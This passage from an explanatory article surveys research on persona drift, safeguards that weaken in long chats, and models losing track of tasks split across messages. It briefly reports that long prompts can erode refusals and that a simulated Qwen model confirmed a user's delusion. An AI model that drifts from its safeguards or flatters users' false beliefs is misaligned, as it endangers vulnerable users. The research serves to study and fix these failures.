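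The fixed schedule added a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. The flexible schedule added one whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its value at turn 4. Each reminder was visible to the model for one reply.

| Reminder | Timing | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
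| Two general sentences | Flexible | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the student | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the student | Flexible | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of specific behaviour | Flexible | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column compares how fast the scores fell after turn 8, when reminders could begin to have an effect. Sending reminders in response to drift had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule, perhaps because the model had to drift before the software reacted. The content of the reminders mattered much more than their timing. In the last row, a separate model was given the behaviours that had become too weak or too strong and wrote two to four sentences to correct them.

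That model used the same ratings that decided the result, which gave it an advantage over the general reminders. The researchers also did not test specific corrections on a fixed schedule. Playing a student with ADHD requires a model to keep acting against its defaults, so the numbers may not apply to an assistant drifting from its usual manner.

### Drift and wanted adaptation

Some changes over a conversation are desirable. A user who asks for short answers wants all later answers to be short, and an assistant that has been told of a penicillin allergy should answer a question about antibiotics differently. These changes, like drift, come from attention to earlier text, so a method that made a model ignore the conversation history would remove them too.

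Ding and colleagues found both effects in the same histories. When a model continued the task with tools, it filled in details such as file paths more accurately after the coding session than after a session about something else. This advantage nearly vanished when the next step belonged to a different task, so the researchers attribute it to the information in the history rather than to the change in manner.

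A practical way to separate adaptation from drift is to ask whether the change serves something the user or developer asked for. Playing a pirate on request is adaptation, but still talking like one when the user turns to a tax question is probably drift. The distinction is harder when the user welcomes the change. The user in Lu and colleagues' simulation wanted Qwen to confirm the delusion, and confirming it fitted the conversation better each time than expressing doubt would have. In such cases, an assistant has to hold to its standards because following the conversation would lead it away from them.

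### Safeguards in long chats

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*, which stated that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give the number of a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. People can also use very long prompts to weaken a model's refusals deliberately, as researchers reported in 2024.

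By October, OpenAI had trained a new version of GPT-5 to recognize distress better (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It also moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. Its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures.

That is a high score on a hard test, though OpenAI designed the test and graded the results itself. The remaining failures could affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, so that share would be about 1.4 million people a week.

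There is still little independent evidence on remedies. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, simulated 27 conversations of 12 turns each with users who held unsupported beliefs. Regular reminders to stay grounded lowered the model's endorsement of those beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. A single safety instruction at the start worked about as well, but the study had only nine simulated users and could easily have missed a difference.

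In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that the company had trained ChatGPT to rely more on the conversation history, using earlier signs of danger to interpret later requests. A question that is harmless on its own can mean something else after a user has described a wish to hurt someone. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

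Some warning signs are spread over several conversations, and a model can't connect them if each conversation starts with an empty context. For rare, serious cases, OpenAI therefore has a model write short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

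## From 2024: losing track of the task in conversation

Models do worse when a user explains a task over several messages than when the user gives the same details in one. This happens even in conversations of a few thousand tokens, which fit easily in the context window and should cause little attention dilution. The model can attend to every detail, so lack of memory can't be the cause. The problem differs from persona drift, since a model can keep its usual manner and still write a program that doesn't do what the user asked.

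Wai-Chung Kwan and colleagues found an early sign of this problem in 2024 with MT-Eval, a benchmark that compared conversations with single-message versions of the same tasks. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the average performance loss in that study at 15%.

### One task in several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that such benchmarks understate the problem, because a model can treat each message in them as a separate small task. They studied requests that start out incomplete. The paper first appeared in 2025, and ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, named it an Outstanding Paper.

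The researchers took instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces called shards. The first shard states the goal, and each of the others adds one detail. In one math problem, the user first asks how much profit Josh made on his house. Later messages add that he paid $80,000, that he spent $50,000 on repairs and that the value rose by 150%.

Each model received the task in three forms:

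- the original instruction in one message
- all the shards as a list in one message
- a conversation that revealed at most one shard per message

In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose the shard that best fitted the model's last reply. The model could attempt an answer after every message, and only its best attempt counted, which gave the conversations an advantage over the other two forms. The study tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each instruction ten times in each form, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations in total. No task needed more than 20,000 tokens, and most needed fewer than 8,000.

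The table shows the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study.

| Task | Original instruction | List of shards | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

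Across all 15 models, scores with the list were 95.1% of the original, so splitting and rewording the instructions did little harm. The conversations lowered scores by 39% on average. Individual models lost between 34% and 50%, and strong models lost about the same share as weak ones. Reasoning tokens did not help, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much as the others.

In a separate test with 31 fairly complex instructions, GPT-4o became much less consistent as soon as the researchers split an instruction across two messages, and splitting it further made a smaller difference. But scores did not fall when the task was translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. The earlier translation stays valid when new sentences arrive, whereas a new condition in a programming task can change the whole program.

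Newer models do somewhat better. By February 2026, the average loss was 33% for models from GPT-5 onwards, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of them lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues measured average losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. These losses are in points rather than percentages of the original score, and they count only the final answer, so they can't be used to extend the trend from 39% to 33%, but they show that the problem persists in recent models.

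### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become unable to do some tasks, or that it now succeeds only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separated the two by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. If $S$ is the set of scores from those runs, then

$$A=\mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S)-\mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

The aptitude $A$ is roughly the model's score on a good run, and the unreliability $U$ is the gap between good and bad runs.

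Suppose a model's average score on ten instructions falls from 90 to 60. If it now always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude has fallen to 60 and its unreliability is zero. If it solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability is 90.

In conversations, the models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell from 83 to 71 in its good runs and from 70 to 20 in its bad runs.

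Removing the randomness from token selection did not eliminate the unreliability in conversation. When GPT-4o always took the most probable token, its unreliability was 2.8 with the original instruction but 29.7 in conversation, where the simulated user also always took the most probable token. Numerical rounding can still change an occasional token, and a small change in an early reply can alter every message that follows.

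### A wrong guess that survives

One of the simulated conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B, shows how this can happen. The user began by asking for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, without giving any details. The model invented four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and estimated their calories instead of asking which ones Andrew had.

The user then mentioned 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. The model added these to its list as a fifth and sixth type, with guessed calorie counts. When the user explained that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, the model applied this to the invented pastries. The last two messages gave 600 calories for a normal cinnamon roll and 450 for a normal muffin. The model correctly calculated

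$$200\times\frac{600}{3}=40{,}000,\qquad 300\times\frac{450}{3}=45{,}000$$

but it did so in separate replies, and its final answer was 45,000 instead of 85,000.

Each correction changed one entry in the list, but none led the model to discard the list and start again from the user's question. With replies limited to 1,000 tokens, the whole conversation used little more than 6,000 tokens, a small part of the model's context window. Both subtotals were in the text, so the model only had to add them.

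### Answering too early

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to premature answers. A model that answers before it has all the details must fill the gaps with assumptions, which then remain in the conversation. On the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and models may wait more often on certain kinds of problem.

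The length of the answers also suggests assumptions left over from earlier attempts. On three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew longer with each attempt. Even correct final programs were on average 27% longer than correct programs written from the original instruction.

Models seem to have trouble judging when they have enough information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports that current models detect when a question lacks information but underestimate how much is missing, and stop asking before they can determine the answer. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average score in conversation only from 59.1 to 60.2.

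### Misreading the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They argue that early guesses are reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful and discourages evasive replies. The trouble is that a model guesses what an average user would want, and may take a user's next message as approval of its guess. They divide success into two parts:

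$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the conversation, $I$ is a possible intention, and $R$ is the reply. If a model identifies the intention correctly 55% of the time, and does the task correctly in 95% of those cases, it will succeed about 52% of the time, assuming that it never answers correctly after misidentifying the intention.

To improve the second part, they added a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. A model then responds to that request instead of to the conversation. The table gives average scores on the four tasks that have a definite correct answer.

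| Model | Original instruction | Conversation | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average for the original instruction, but its four scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered roughly 60% of the loss. A tool that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score to only 56.5, and a summary raised it to only 54.7. This supports the view that forgetting is not the main problem.

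Part of Liu and colleagues' theory does not fit the test. They argue that a more capable model could not solve the problem because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. But by the last message the user has supplied every shard, and models usually succeed when they get the same shards as a list. One of the mediator's rules was to collect details only from the user and ignore the model's replies, so its success may come partly from removing those replies.

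### Relying on earlier replies

Chen and colleagues call a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning "contextual inertia". It resembles self-conditioning in long tasks, although here an earlier reply can be a reasonable guess that becomes wrong only when the user adds a detail. They collected wrong final answers to problems that the model usually solved when given in a single message, and used GPT-4o to find the cause of each error. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last turn.

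GPT-4o may have misidentified some causes, but two experiments with reminders by Laban and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one, each user message repeated all the earlier shards. In the other, the user ended an unsuccessful conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong and listing every shard again.

| Form of the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| List of shards in a new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
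| Conversation | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Conversation with earlier shards repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Conversation with a full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the full list came at the end of an old conversation than when it came at the start of a new one. The most obvious difference is that the old conversation also contained the model's own replies.

To test the effect of those replies, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 2.7 points, compared with an average loss of 18.6 points from using a conversation. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calls to software tools but fell by 13.3 for Python functions, where the model probably needed its earlier code. On tasks with right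 or wrong answers, the change corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but introduced errors in 195 of 1,329 correct ones.

The length of the replies did not explain the gains. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match each reply's original length raised scores by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for using the word once.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements made no difference to the result, while about a third improved it and a tenth made it worse. Some of the improvement came from generating the later replies again. In a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than regenerating the conversation without the replacement.

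So a model's own replies cause some of the failures, but they also contain work it needs. They probably don't cause all of the failures, because even without them the model has to combine details from several messages, and may answer the latest one as if it were the whole task.

### How much history real chats need

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from two public collections. The researchers had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer users' messages with the full conversation history and with four reduced versions of it. They then used GPT-5 to compare the answers.

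| History given to the model | Quality compared with full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the previous message and reply | Often about the same |
| User's messages only | Slightly worse |
| None | Much worse |

The first two versions used about an eighth as much context as the full history. Summaries also made the new answers about 25% shorter, because the models repeated less of what they had already written.

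So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the later messages could stand alone. Others contained enough detail for the model to start again from the user's messages. The model needed its earlier replies when the user referred to something in them. In one conversation, the user asked for citations and then wrote that the second one was not working, a message that makes no sense without the list. Requests to fix a program can likewise depend on the code the model wrote, as the losses in Li and colleagues' Python tests suggest.

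Keeping unnecessary replies did some harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 of GPT-5.2's answers and flagged 14.3% for carrying over an error or an unwanted feature from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for a program that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The new program kept a setting that suited only the old method. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote correct code.

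Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in 96 of the flagged cases with unrelated text of the same length, then repeated the check. Every carried-over error disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but is otherwise unsurprising because the replacement text did not contain the error.

### Simulated users

Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. Unlike most real users, they have one fixed goal, add a detail in every message and always supply everything by the end. They also rarely object to a wrong assumption. A real user would probably have told Llama that Andrew had no croissants, which might have saved the conversation.

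Some of these features matter less than they seem to. Losses were already large with two messages, and they remained large when Liu and colleagues presented the details in a logical order. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of conversations by hand and found that mistakes by the simulation software had put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them. Real people also often make incomplete requests. In an earlier study that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat gave all its details only 34% of the time.

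Laban and colleagues believe that losses in real use are larger, because real users also change their minds, misunderstand replies and give up. That is plausible for a long task with changing requirements. But many real messages don't depend on earlier ones, so the 39% figure is not an estimate of how much worse an ordinary chat becomes. The real conversations confirm that a model's earlier replies can make its later answers worse.

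### Starting again

For users, the simplest remedy is to open a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then using the result as the new request. The user should check the result first, because a model can leave something out or include its own assumptions. The mediator worked in a similar way and recovered only part of the loss.

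Repeating the user's earlier messages can work better when a model searches for documents before it answers. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with questions that required several facts. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. With some search systems, repeating the earlier clues in each message almost removed the loss. In these cases the missing details had affected which documents the model received, so better searches could fix much of the problem.

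### Training on conversations

Developers can also train models on tasks that arrive in pieces. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward based on what the model would have written if it had received everything at once. For a final reply with $n$ tokens $m_1,\dots,m_n$, the reward is

$$R=R_v+\frac{1}{G}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_0(m_t\mid x,\,m_{<t})\right)^{1/n}$$

$R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $G$ is the number of replies the model writes to each conversation during training. $P_0$ is the probability the original model gives a token after receiving the complete request $x$ in a single message. If a three-token reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the cube root of the expression in brackets is 0.71. A reply that depends on an abandoned assumption would usually be improbable after the complete request, so it receives a smaller reward.

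The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B, which was trained only on mathematics. In the last column, the user first gives a complete problem with wrong numbers and then corrects them.

| Training | Mathematics | Python | Mathematics with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 77.2% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 83.9% | 47.2% | 88.2% |
| Full reward | 90.3% | 55.2% | 89.8% |

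Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, rewarded models both for correct answers and for declining to answer too soon. Chen and colleagues compared this method with their own on Qwen2.5-7B, dividing the model's score in conversation by its score with a single message. The ratio rose from 0.55 to 0.76 with the reward for waiting and to 0.74 with their own method. Waiting can't help when the first request looks complete but contains a mistake, because the model has no reason to wait and must later revise the answer it gave.

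Another approach is to train a model to keep a short running record of the task instead of attending to a growing history. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* that training this way on school mathematics alone significantly improved accuracy in conversation, and that the benefit carried over to harder problems and to questions about long texts. These models also beat models trained on full histories when both received the full history in the test. Learning to update a record therefore seems to have improved how they used the conversation itself, as well as shortening their input.
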